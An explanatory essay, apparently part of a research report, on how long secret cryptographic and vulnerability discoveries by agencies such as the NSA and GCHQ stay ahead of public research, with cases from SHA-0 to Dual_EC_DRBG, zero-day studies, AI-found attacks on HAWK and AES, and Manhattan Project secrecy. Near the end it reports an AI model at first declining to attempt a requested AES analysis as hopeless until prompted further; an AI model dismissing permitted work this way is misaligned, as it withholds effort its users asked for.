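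But the visitor seems to have missed the importance of two talks. In one, Mitsuru Matsui and a colleague presented an attack that broke the four-round version of the FEAL cipher using only five known messages. The visitor remarked that it had become popular to pick on FEAL. Matsui extended the approach to DES the following year, and it became linear cryptanalysis. In the other talk, Tom Berson applied differential cryptanalysis to one round of MD5, a widely used function for condensing messages. The visitor admired the analysis but saw no reason to think that anyone could attack consecutive rounds together, which Chinese researchers did in 2004.

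He may have known more than he wrote, since the newsletter was classified only Confidential. He also may not have worked on these problems himself. Still, someone who knew that both lines of work led to serious attacks would probably have warned his colleagues that outsiders were getting close.

### SHA-0

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short, fixed-length digest. People usually sign the digest instead of the whole message because it is quicker. If an attacker finds a collision, meaning two messages with the same digest, a signature on one is also valid for the other.

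The NSA designed the Secure Hash Algorithm, now called SHA-0, and NIST adopted it as a federal standard in May 1993. Its digests are 160 bits long, so an attacker who hashes messages at random can expect to find a collision, meaning any two messages with the same digest, after about 2⁸⁰ attempts.

On 22 April 1994, NIST announced that NSA researchers had found a "minor flaw" in SHA-0, a formula the NSA itself had designed. SHA-0 divides each block of a message into sixteen 32-bit words and expands them to eighty, making each new word by XORing four earlier ones. The correction rotates each new word by one bit. *Thoughts on the NSA's correction to SHA* (1994), a mailing-list post, pointed out that this took one extra line of assembly-language code. NIST gave the exact change in *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (1994) but did not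 explain the flaw. It approved the corrected version, SHA-1, in April 1995.

Outsiders had a likely explanation by August 1998. *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*, by Chabaud and Joux, described a way to find a collision in about 2⁶¹ steps, roughly 500,000 times less work than the random search. The attacker flips one bit in one of the eighty words, then flips bits in the next five words to cancel the effects. If the cancellation works every time, the original and altered messages have the same digest.

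The attacker cannot choose the eighty words freely, because they all come from the original sixteen. But in SHA-0, the bits in each position depend only on earlier bits in the same position, so the attacker can treat each position separately. That leaves only 65,536 possible patterns to check, of which 128 satisfy the basic requirements. SHA-1's one-bit rotation mixes the positions and prevents this shortcut. Chabaud and Joux found patterns with 27 initial flips for SHA-0, but calculated that a pattern for SHA-1 would almost certainly need at least 100. Each flip reduces the chance of success at least fourfold, so their attack was useless against SHA-1.

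The NSA had found its flaw by April 1994, so the rediscovery gap is about four years and four months if the two attacks were the same. It may be about a year shorter, because the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang independently found the same attack path in 1997. It is unlikely to be longer than five years and three months, because the NSA would hardly have let NIST adopt SHA-0 in May 1993 if it already knew of a flaw that it later corrected. The NSA has never published its attack, which may have been different or better.

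The open discovery was also partly a government one. Chabaud and Joux worked at a French military electronics center, which let them publish.

Joux announced an actual SHA-0 collision in 2004, after about 80,000 hours of computer time. In 2005, Wang and two colleagues described an attack on SHA-1 that needed about 2⁶⁹ steps, fewer than a random search would take. The NSA's correction had held against published attacks for about ten years. Nobody outside the agency knows whether it had anticipated the 2005 attack.

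### Skipjack

The NSA developed the Skipjack cipher for the Clipper chip, an encryption device proposed in 1993 that would have let the government recover users' keys. According to Schneier, the agency began designing the cipher in 1985. Skipjack uses an 80-bit key and 32 rounds. The NSA let five outside cryptographers review the design in 1993 but otherwise kept it secret until declassifying it on 24 June 1998.

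Academics started publishing results the next day. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) dated their first notes 25 June in *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*. By 2 July they had broken a version that omitted three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations. The attack needed about 500 chosen messages and took seconds on a personal computer.

Their best-known result came from a new form of differential cryptanalysis. An ordinary differential attack uses differences that occur unusually often, but *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) used differences that can never occur.

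Skipjack encrypts four 16-bit words at a time. If two messages differ only in the second word before round 5, their fourth words must be identical after round 16. But if they differ only in the first word after round 28, working backward shows that their fourth words must be different after round 16. No pair of messages can therefore meet both conditions, whatever the key. An attacker tries possible keys for the outer rounds and rejects any that would produce this impossible combination. With enough message pairs, this eliminates nearly all the wrong keys.

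The method works against 31 of Skipjack's 32 rounds, but the cipher was further from being broken than that suggests. The 31-round attack takes about 2⁷⁸ steps, while trying every key takes 2⁸⁰, and it needs 2⁶⁴ bits of memory, or about two million terabytes. The attack becomes much faster only when more rounds are removed, taking 2⁴⁹ steps against 26 rounds and 2²⁷ against 25.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this narrow margin. Blaze thought Skipjack's resistance to new attacks suggested that the NSA had sophisticated design tools that outsiders were only beginning to match. According to the encyclopedia article *Impossible differential cryptanalysis*, Schneier speculated that the NSA had not known about impossible differentials. Biham and his colleagues pointed out that the general idea was old. British codebreakers had used it in the Second World War to reject wrong guesses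 about the German Enigma machine, which never encrypted a letter as itself.

The full 32-round Skipjack may have survived because the NSA calculated how many rounds it needed, or because 32 was a convenient number that turned out to be enough. Nobody knows whether or when the agency discovered impossible differentials, so we can't use Skipjack to measure the time between a secret discovery and its public rediscovery.

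The rest of the Clipper system was less impressive. In 1994 Blaze showed that users could forge the data field that was supposed to give the government access to their keys. The field's checksum had only 16 bits, so a user could try random values until one passed.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Computers need random numbers to make keys, and someone who can predict the numbers can reproduce the keys. In June 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. The generator uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be combined by a form of addition. The standard did not explain how *P* and *Q* were chosen.

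Powers mod 23 can stand in for the curve in a small example. Let *Q* be 5 and *P* be 10. The generator keeps a secret number, its state, which starts at 4. It outputs 5⁴ mod 23, which is 4, and makes its next state 10⁴ mod 23, which is 18. An outsider who sees only the output should not be able to find the next state. But whoever chose the constants may know that 10 is 5³ mod 23. That person can cube the output to get 4³ mod 23, which is 18, the next state. They can then predict the next output, 5¹⁸ mod 23, which is 6.

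The real generator hides 16 bits of each output, so an attacker who knows the relation between *P* and *Q* has to try 65,536 possibilities, which takes very little time. The relation acts like a private key. Without it, an attacker would have to solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve at that size.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft demonstrated the possible trap door at a conference in August 2007, fourteen months after NIST published the standard. Two researchers at Certicom had described the same weakness in a patent application filed in January 2005. Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse the NSA of planting the trap door. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents from Snowden appeared to confirm that it had, and NIST dropped the generator from its recommendations the following year. Nobody has published the secret relation between the points.

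Schneier had expected such an obvious problem to keep people from using the generator, but the security company RSA made it the default in one of its products. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that included setting this default. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its product.

Outsiders already knew the mathematics needed for the trap door, whose central calculation is the one in the Diffie–Hellman key exchange. The NSA's advantage was its influence over standards and suppliers, which kept a suspect generator in use for six years after the 2007 demonstration.

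### The Flame collision

In May 2012, researchers announced the discovery of Flame, spying software that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. It spread partly by posing as a Windows update, which required a digital certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft.

Microsoft was still signing some certificates using MD5. Flame's makers created two certificates with the same MD5 digest, a harmless one that Microsoft's system would sign and another that let them sign software. Because the digests matched, Microsoft's signature on the first was also valid for the second.

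MD5 was already a known risk. In August 2004, NIST (2004) reported that researchers had announced breaks of several hash functions, including MD5. To forge a useful certificate, an attacker must be able to choose different beginnings for the two colliding documents, which an ordinary collision doesn't allow. Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published a way to do this in 2007. In December 2008, they and several colleagues used it to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website.

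Stevens examined Flame's certificate in June 2012 and found that Flame's makers had used an unpublished variant. This showed that they had expert cryptanalysts, but not that they were ahead. The forged certificate was dated February 2010, fourteen months after the public forgery. Flame's makers may have developed their method before 2007, but no released evidence dates it. The Washington Post reported that the United States and Israel had built Flame together, but neither government confirmed this.

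Flame's makers could use a collision eight years after academics broke MD5 because a major company still relied on it. In 1989, NSA staff had discussed this gap between published theory and actual systems.

### GCHQ's Soliloquy

A large quantum computer would break RSA and Diffie–Hellman, so cryptographers are looking for replacements. In 2007 a researcher at CESG, GCHQ's information security arm, designed a candidate called Soliloquy. Its security relied on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes a lattice, and the private key is an unusually short mathematical element that generates it.

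From 2010 to 2013, CESG worked out how a quantum computer could recover that element. The quantum computer would find a generator of the lattice, probably a long one, and an ordinary computer would then shorten it. CESG abandoned the scheme and disclosed both its design and an outline of the attack in October 2014.

Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren had published an encryption scheme with very similar keys by 2010, so GCHQ's lead on the design was about three years. Its lead on the attack is harder to measure. Academics were already raising doubts about such lattices in early 2014. They had supplied the missing proofs by 2016, but they had CESG's outline to work from, so nobody can tell how long the proofs would have taken without it.

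Soliloquy also shows that GCHQ's secret work did not produce a better replacement for RSA. The agency spent years on a scheme it had to discard, while public researchers pursued a related idea and ran into the same problem.

### What the Snowden documents showed

Files leaked by Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave outsiders their broadest view of the agency since it was founded. *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (Rogaway, 2015) cites the leaked 2013 budget, which allotted the NSA $10.3 billion, including $1 billion for "cryptanalysis and exploitation services" and $429 million for research and technology. The budget also described investment in groundbreaking ways to defeat encryption.

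The published documents mainly show the agencies getting around encryption, and they describe no mathematical attack that was unknown to the open field. The NSA influenced standards, persuaded companies to weaken products, broke into computers and collected keys. Rogaway mentions that the agencies hacked Gemalto, a maker of SIM cards, to steal the keys that protect mobile calls. An agency might steal keys because it cannot break the cipher, but it might also do so because theft takes fewer resources than using an attack that works. Snowden said in June 2013 that properly implemented strong encryption could be relied on.

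One set of documents suggested that the NSA was decrypting large amounts of traffic from virtual private networks, which encrypt a user's internet connection. In 2015, David Adrian and colleagues offered an explanation that relied only on public mathematics. Many of these networks used the same 1,024-bit prime number for their Diffie–Hellman key exchanges. An organization could perform one enormous calculation for that prime and then break individual connections with little further computation. The researchers estimated that a machine to do this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that breaking a single prime would expose about two-thirds of the servers they surveyed.

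Academics had foreseen this danger. The NSA's visitor to Eurocrypt reported that Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, had described 1,024-bit numbers in 1992 as "maybe not out of reach". If Adrian and his colleagues are right, the NSA's lead was in money and computing equipment.

The absence of a secret breakthrough from the published Snowden files is meaningful but limited evidence. Journalists published only a fraction of the files and withheld some technical details at officials' request. Snowden may also have lacked access to the agency's most closely guarded mathematics.

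### Thirty years or three

In a forum discussion about secret government AI, a commenter who had worked in cryptography wrote that people in the field generally considered the NSA 20 to 30 years ahead of public research. The commenter added that the agency's mathematicians mostly ignored academics because the academics were behind. When someone in another discussion claimed a similar lead of about 30 years, a skeptic called it impossible and offered to bet against it at 15 to 1. The skeptic accepted a possible lead of perhaps three years across the whole field, and ten in a narrow area that few outsiders studied.

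Supporters of the longer estimate cited three examples, none of which supports a figure of 30 years. For DES, the documented gap is sixteen years and concerns one attack, differential cryptanalysis. In public-key cryptography, GCHQ, not the NSA, made the secret discoveries, and its longest lead was under six and a half years. The third example, the NSA's promotion of flawed elliptic-curve methods, appears to refer to Dual_EC_DRBG, which depended on influence over standards and which outsiders understood almost immediately.

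The skeptic also overreached in saying that all these cases together would imply a lead of about five years at most, since the DES case alone contradicts that. The skeptic also said of DES that IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis and gave it to the NSA, which may be true but is unproven.

The cases after 1990 fit the shorter estimate much better.

| Case | Agency's knowledge | Open field's knowledge | What the dates show |
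|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in SHA-0 | By April 1994 | 1997 to 1998 | About three to five years |
| Skipjack and impossible differentials | Unknown | 1998 | No measurable lead |
| Trap door in Dual_EC_DRBG | Unknown, but in a standard by June 2006 | January 2005 to August 2007 | No demonstrated lead |
| Forged certificates using MD5 | Flame certificate dated February 2010 | December 2008 | No demonstrated lead |
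| Soliloquy's design | 2007 | By 2010 | About three years |

The dates show that the agencies were not decades ahead on every problem. They cannot rule out a long lead on a particular problem, because five cases are a small sample and leave out any discovery that is still secret.

In 2003 the NSA approved AES, a cipher that two Belgian academics had designed and published, for protecting Top Secret information. Public researchers could evidently design a cipher that met the agency's standard for its most important secrets. The NSA might still have known more than they did about breaking weaker ciphers.

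Heavy censorship of old documents is poor evidence of a long lead, because the censored pages can contain material that is already public. When Schneier asked his readers to look for anything interesting in Stahly's history of NSA codebreaking, one of them noticed that the index still listed the topics on the blacked-out pages. One fully censored page covers Alan Turing, the mathematician Bill Tutte and the German Tunny cipher machine of the Second World War, and how Tunny was broken has been public for years. Other censored pages could still conceal unknown methods.

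Blaze suspected that the NSA's largest advantages were in areas that few civilians researched, such as recovering information from unfamiliar radio signals. He thought public researchers had probably become serious competitors in cryptography. His view is close to the skeptic's estimate of a short lead overall and longer ones in neglected areas, although neither of them could measure what the agency still keeps secret.

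## How quickly secret findings are rediscovered

How long outsiders take to rediscover a secret finding depends on how many are looking and how likely each is to succeed. Estimating the rate of rediscovery requires many cases, and the only large samples of secret or unpublished findings are of software flaws.

### A simple model

Suppose *n* outside groups work independently, and each finds the secret result at a rate of *r* per year. When *r* is small, it is roughly a group's chance of success in any one year. The groups' combined rate is *nr*. The chance that none of them has found the result after *t* years is *e*⁻ⁿʳᵗ, and the expected rediscovery gap is 1/(*nr*) years. The half-life, the time at which outsiders have a 50% chance of having found the result, is 0.693/(*nr*) years.

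If five groups each have a rediscovery rate of 2% a year, the combined rate is 10%. The expected gap is ten years and the half-life is about seven. But about one in seven such secrets would last more than twenty years, and one in ten would be rediscovered within a year.

Because luck matters so much, one case is weak evidence of the underlying rate. Based on the sixteen-year gap for differential cryptanalysis alone, the 95% confidence interval for the expected gap runs from about four years to more than 600.

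Three things raise the rate of rediscovery. The first is more researchers, since doubling *n* halves the expected gap. If a field is growing, secrets will be rediscovered sooner than today's rate implies. At a steady 2% a year for all outsiders combined, the half-life of a secret is 35 years. If the rate starts at 2% but doubles every five years, the half-life is about 13 years.

Published work raises *r* for every group at once. When a paper solves all but the last step of a problem, many groups can attempt that step, and several may succeed at nearly the same time. The groups are then no longer independent and the rate is no longer steady, so the formula is less accurate.

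Knowing that a solution exists can raise both *n* and *r*, because more groups try and they give up less easily.

### Merton on multiple discovery

The sociologist Robert K. Merton argued in his 1961 paper *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* that scientific discoveries are normally made independently by two or more people. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 discoveries made this way, 179 of which had exactly two discoverers. He thought that many discoveries with only one known discoverer would also have been made by others if the first publication had not led other scientists to drop their work.

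If Merton was right, outsiders should rediscover secret findings more often than published ones. A scientist who reads that someone has solved her problem usually moves on, but she keeps working if the solution is classified.

Merton collected discoveries that already had more than one discoverer, so his examples cannot show how long rediscovery takes on average. Measuring a rate requires a list of findings that was compiled before anyone knew whether outsiders would match them.

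### RAND's sample of secret software flaws

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to interfere with a computer, and an exploit is code that uses that flaw. A vulnerability is called a zero-day if the software's maker has not released a fix. Intelligence agencies and criminals both collect zero-days.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, examined 207 exploits dating from 2002 to 2016 from a private research group that the study calls BUSBY. For each exploit, Ablon and Bogart checked whether anyone else had made the underlying flaw public by March 2016.

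| What had happened to the flaw | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Outsiders had made it public | 75 |
| Still unknown, in software that its maker maintained | 66 |
| Still unknown, in software that nobody maintained | 13 |
| Programmers had removed it by chance while rewriting the code | 21 |
| BUSBY had disclosed it | 8 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

Ablon and Bogart then imagined an owner who goes through this stockpile once a year and discards every exploit whose flaw has become public. In the median year, the owner would discard 5.76% of the exploits. If that rate held every year, half the stockpile would be gone in about 12 years.

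If the owner checks every 90 days instead, the median loss is 0.87%, which implies a half-life of almost 20 years. A steady rate would give the same half-life for both intervals. The estimates differ partly because discoveries come in clusters, so a typical short interval contains few or none. For 30-day intervals, the median loss is zero, which would imply an infinite half-life.

The study also estimated lifetimes directly from 127 exploits with known discovery dates. The flaws they used were either still secret in maintained software or had been published by outsiders. It estimated that half of such exploits would survive for at least 5.07 years and that the average lifetime was 6.9 years. The median is less than half the 12 years implied by the yearly figure.

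The two calculations cover different exploits. The direct estimate leaves out flaws that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code. Outsiders never published those flaws while they existed, so leaving them out makes lifetimes look too short. The stockpile calculation includes them, along with flaws whose status was uncertain. Some of the uncertain ones may already have been public, so this calculation probably makes lifetimes look too long. A half-life of 5 to 12 years is a reasonable reading of the data.

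The steady-rate model fits the 127 exploits fairly well but underestimates how many were found early. With a median of 5.07 years, it predicts that outsiders would find a quarter of the flaws within 2.1 years, but they took 1.5 years. Some flaws are probably easier to find than others and become public first.

Other sellers' exploits may have shorter lifetimes. Brown, of the security company Exodus, told Motherboard that in his experience the average was closer to one year and the maximum was three (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). The few BUSBY exploits that used flaws bought from outsiders also lasted less time than its others, 1.4 years on average.

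These half-lives are long even though many people look for vulnerabilities. People in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that there were between 300 and 3,000 top researchers. At the 5.76% rate, if 1,000 people accounted for all the rediscoveries, each would have about a 1 in 17,000 chance per year of finding any given flaw. The chance may be so low because software has many flaws, and someone who wants to break into a phone can use whichever one they find. But a scientific problem widely recognized as important may have only one or two good solutions, so people working on it are more likely to find the same thing.

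### Why another study found higher rates

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used a much larger public sample of 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity. They took the records from the bug trackers and disclosure lists of four software projects and counted how often a second party reported the same flaw. The table converts their results to half-lives by treating each result as a steady yearly rate.

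| Software | Vulnerabilities | Share reported again | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 1,798 | 10.8% | 6 years |
| Firefox browser | 472 | 14.0% | 4.6 years |
| Android phone system | 352 | 21.9% | 2.8 years |
| OpenSSL encryption library | 57 | 3.5% | 19 years |
| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% | 5.1 years |

The OpenSSL figure rests on only two duplicates, and the project kept poor records of them. The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL's code for years before a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL credits only the Google researcher, so the study's count misses this well-known duplicate.

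The other half-lives are unreliable too, because the reports did not arrive at a steady rate. Second parties reported 6.9% of the Chrome flaws within a month of the first report. At that pace they would have reported 58% within a year, but they reported only 10.2%. One reason is that people rarely report a flaw after the maker has published a fix, so the count leaves out people who might still have found the flaw independently.

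Herr and colleagues attribute most of the difference between their result and RAND's to the studies' different questions and data. RAND started with flaws that a skilled private group had kept secret for use in exploits, and followed them for years. Herr and colleagues, in their larger study, started with flaws already reported to the software maker and looked for a second report before the fix came out. Reported flaws are probably easier to find on average. They also counted a rediscovery when the second finder was the software maker itself, including Google's automated testing system, while RAND counted only flaws that had become public.

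The private group's flaws are probably more like those an intelligence agency holds, although outsiders cannot check this. In their first version, Herr and colleagues applied their rates to an estimate of the NSA's stockpile. They later removed that calculation and said that no public research showed how government-held flaws differ from others.

### EternalBlue

A leak can end a secret lead before independent researchers rediscover the finding. EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows network file sharing. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and had warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April.

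In May, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread among computers whose owners had not installed the fix. It locked files in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. NotPetya used the same exploit in June. *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) used the two attacks to illustrate the danger of governments leaving flaws unfixed in order to exploit them.

The leak ended the secrecy after five years, so five years is a minimum for how long independent rediscovery would have taken. By RAND's figures, between half and three-quarters of comparable secrets would have lasted at least that long.

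Herr and colleagues noted that only one of five serious vulnerabilities in the Shadow Brokers' release had already turned up in attacks and been fixed. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20%, but they warned against relying on it because nobody outside the NSA knows what share of its stockpile leaked.

### AI systems that search for flaws

The 2017 studies predate AI models that can find large numbers of flaws. Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software the company tested, including several major encryption libraries. This is the company's own claim, and it does not include a rate. Cryptography Engineering's *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) described the model as still unreleased in late July.

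Those flaws were programming mistakes. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced that the model had also found a weakness in the mathematics of HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. In May, NIST had advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to the third round of its selection process, according to The Hacker News (2026).

To recover a HAWK private key, an attacker has to find a hidden transformation between two lattices, the many-dimensional grids that Soliloquy also used. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed in *HAWK* that this would become much easier for an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry of the lattice (a way of rearranging it that leaves it unchanged), but they did not show how to find one. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) describes the symmetry that the model found and how to compute it.

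The attack halves HAWK's effective key length. On HAWK-256, a small version published as a target for codebreakers, it cuts the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The full-size versions remain impractical to break.

Anthropic says that finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. The researcher who supervised the model had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialize in lattices, and mainly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas.

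The HAWK case shows how published work can speed up a discovery. The model reviewed the literature, and the 2025 paper had already explained why a symmetry would be valuable. If an agency had secretly known of the symmetry, its lead would have ended about a year after that paper appeared. No public evidence suggests that any agency knew of it.

People confirmed the result quickly because they could run the attack. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company newsletter, reports that a cryptographer verified it within about five hours of the public announcement and that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme after about 17 hours. Anthropic had told the designers in June, so they'd had weeks to consider the result before the announcement.

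A second result shows how much expectations matter. Anthropic asked the model to improve attacks on weakened versions of AES, the standard cipher. The model's first response was that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. A researcher replied that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and so do not try. After further prompting and several days of work, the model found a way to make the best known attack of its type on seven-round AES 200 to 800 times faster. Full AES has at least ten rounds, and even the seven-round attack needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which is impossible in practice.

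The model found the central idea of the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed almost a month to become confident that the attack was correct. If AI systems produce many such claims, checking them may become the slowest step in rediscovery.

Neither result measures how fast outsiders now rediscover secrets, because nobody has shown that a secret holder found either attack first. But they suggest that *n* and *r* are rising. More groups can afford a $100,000 search than can employ a team of specialists, and a search may take only days. If AI raised the combined rate tenfold, a 12-year half-life would fall to about 14 months.

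Groups that use the same model may also find the same flaws, because they search in similar ways. Duplicate discoveries would then be more common than the formula for independent groups predicts. But an organization with a better model than any other group has could find flaws that the others cannot yet find, and the length of its lead would depend on how soon they got a comparable model.

Finding a flaw is also different from exploiting it. CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms* mentions a recent report that the many newly found bugs had not materially changed the threat level across the internet.

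### What the samples leave out

Any collection of known cases omits secrets that are still secret, which makes leads look too short. Suppose an agency makes 100 discoveries at once, and outsiders rediscover half of the remaining ones every five years. A historian who counts the rediscoveries after ten years will find about 75, with an average lead of 3.9 years. Once outsiders have found the rest, the average for all 100 will be 7.2 years.

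RAND could partly correct for this because it knew about BUSBY's undiscovered flaws and how long each had lasted so far. But the study omitted an estimated 20 to 30 recent exploits because of current operations. Most of those were probably still secret, so omitting them also shortens the estimate. Historians of intelligence agencies cannot make this correction because they do not know how many secrets remain.

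RAND also couldn't see flaws that other agencies or criminals had found and kept secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the study measured how often flaws became public, while critics of government stockpiles worry more about adversaries who find them in secret. Missing those discoveries makes rivals seem to take longer to find the same flaws than they really do.

Famous cases also make leads look longer than they usually are. If an agency has twenty secrets with an expected gap of ten years each, the longest gap will average about 36 years. Writers are more likely to write about that secret than about one that outsiders matched in six months. An agency has little reason to announce that it rediscovered something academics had already published.

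Most failed secret projects are also missing from the public record, which makes secret research look more productive than it is. If an agency runs ten projects, and one gains a ten-year lead while nine produce nothing, the average lead is one year per project, but someone who knows only about the success will estimate ten. GCHQ's Soliloquy is a rare example of a failure that was made public.

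## Large secret projects and what secrecy costs them

A few people can keep a mathematical attack or a software flaw to themselves, but building an atomic bomb takes factories. The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, hid its purpose from nearly all Americans for three years, but Soviet spies obtained the design that the first Soviet bomb copied. The project did excellent work in secret, and people have argued ever since about whether an organization can keep that up for long. Economists have measured how secrecy harms other inventors, but there is little evidence of how it affects the organization that keeps the secret.

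### Hiding the factories

When President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, he said the project had cost $2 billion and employed 125,000 people at the peak of construction. More than 65,000 were still running the plants. The largest plants were at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which separated uranium, and at Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. Physicists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs.

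The Army could not hide buildings of that size from the people who worked in them or lived nearby, so it hid their purpose. Most workers knew only their own task. In 1943 the government's censorship office asked newspapers not to mention atomic research, and nearly all complied. Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about the Hanford plant that year. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to drop the inquiry, and he did. Truman learned what the plant made only after he became president in April 1945.

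The Manhattan Project's sites were remote, and no satellites existed to photograph them, whereas satellites now photograph large AI data centers. But some of the science was already public. In March 1944 the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* printed a story by Cleve Cartmill about a uranium bomb. Army investigators suspected a leak, but Cartmill had relied on research published before the war.

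### The halt to publishing

Physicists began keeping atomic secrets before the government did. Two German chemists reported in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realized that each split might release neutrons that split more atoms, which would make a bomb possible. He asked his colleagues not to publish their work on fission. A group in Paris refused and published its results that spring, and physicists wrote about a hundred papers on fission during the year. American journals began systematically withholding such papers only in 1940, when the basic idea was already widely available in physics libraries.

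Szilard did keep one result out of print that may have affected the German reactor program. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split more atoms. Measurements at Columbia University in 1940 showed that very pure graphite would work. Soon afterward, a German physicist tested less pure graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the Germans ignored graphite for the rest of the war and turned to heavy water, which was much scarcer. Publishing the Columbia result might have alerted them to the mistake, although the cost of purifying graphite may also have put them off.

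The halt in publication itself alerted a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, to the American bomb project. He had published a finding about fission with a colleague in 1940. In early 1942, while serving in the Soviet air force, he went to a university library in Voronezh to see how physicists abroad had responded. He found no responses, and he noticed that the leading American researchers on fission had stopped publishing about it. He concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

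Flerov had worked out that a secret project existed but had learned nothing about its methods. Stalin's government restarted uranium research that autumn. It is unclear how much the letter influenced the decision, because Soviet intelligence had been receiving British reports on the bomb since the autumn of 1941.

### Espionage and the Soviet bomb

The two most important spies were physicists at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, came with a British team. Ted Hall, the youngest physicist on the project, was 19 when he offered to help the Soviets. Each man separately gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts.

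This design was especially useful to the Soviets because they were short of good uranium ore. The United States and Britain had bought up much of the world's best ore to keep it from other countries. A simpler kind of bomb fires one piece of uranium into another, but it needs a lot of uranium-235, a rare form that is hard to separate from the rest. The stolen design used plutonium instead, which the Soviets could make from their poorer ore. Getting the design from two sources also made them more confident that it was not a trick by American counterintelligence.

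The spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, including methods of separating uranium and plans of the Oak Ridge plant. One spy also supplied a tiny sample of uranium-235. Soviet engineers still had to build their own industry, but they did it, and the documents helped. Kelly Johnson's boast that the Soviets could not have copied an American spy plane from its blueprints therefore does not apply here.

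American officials also revealed the outline of the project themselves when, on 11 August 1945, they published the Smyth Report, a technical history that left out the most sensitive details. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, hoped that an official account would discourage unofficial ones. He thought the important secrets were the advanced technical ones, while his critics thought the general outline would save a rival a lot of time. The historian Michael Gordin has judged the critics more right than wrong, since the Soviets used the report as a guide to separation methods and a checklist of problems, and trained thousands of engineers with it.

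| What the United States kept to itself | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project's purpose, hidden from the public | Army sets up the project, August 1942 | Truman's announcement, 6 August 1945 | 3 years |
| The fact that the bomb worked, hidden from the public | First test, 16 July 1945 | Truman's announcement, 6 August 1945 | 3 weeks |
| A working bomb | First test, 16 July 1945 | First Soviet test, 29 August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |

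The announcement of the atomic bomb astonished the public, but Stalin had known about the project for years. When Truman told him at the Potsdam conference on 24 July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, Stalin showed little curiosity, and some of the Americans and British present wondered whether he had understood.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb just over four years after the United States did, sooner than American analysts had expected. In July 1949, eight weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA estimated that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. American officials overestimated their lead partly because they did not yet know how much Soviet spies had taken.

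Estimates of the time the spies saved range from about one and a half to three years. A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that espionage had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway wrote that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. Their second test, in September 1951, partly supports the earlier date, because that bomb was a lighter and more powerful design of their own, though its designers had also studied the American design. So without the spies, the gap might have been six or seven years.

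That is still far shorter than the three decades that Russia and China took to fly a stealth fighter. Stalin made the bomb his country's most urgent project within weeks of Hiroshima, and Soviet physicists were among the best in the world. Secrecy does little to slow a capable rival that knows a weapon works and will commit almost any resources to building it.

### Kantrowitz's argument

Kantrowitz (1989) thought that the Manhattan Project worked well only because its secrecy was new, though many people see it as proof that secret research works well. Kantrowitz had founded an industrial laboratory and helped work out how to bring missile warheads back through the atmosphere. In *The Weapon of Openness*, he accepted that countries should hide such things as the positions of submarines, but he opposed long-term secrecy about technology in peacetime.

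Kantrowitz started from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances by trying out ideas and eliminating errors, and he argued that secrecy interferes with both. New ideas rarely gain acceptance from the bottom of a hierarchy, so an inventor usually has to convince people outside it first. In a secret project, the inventor may not be allowed to tell anyone outside.

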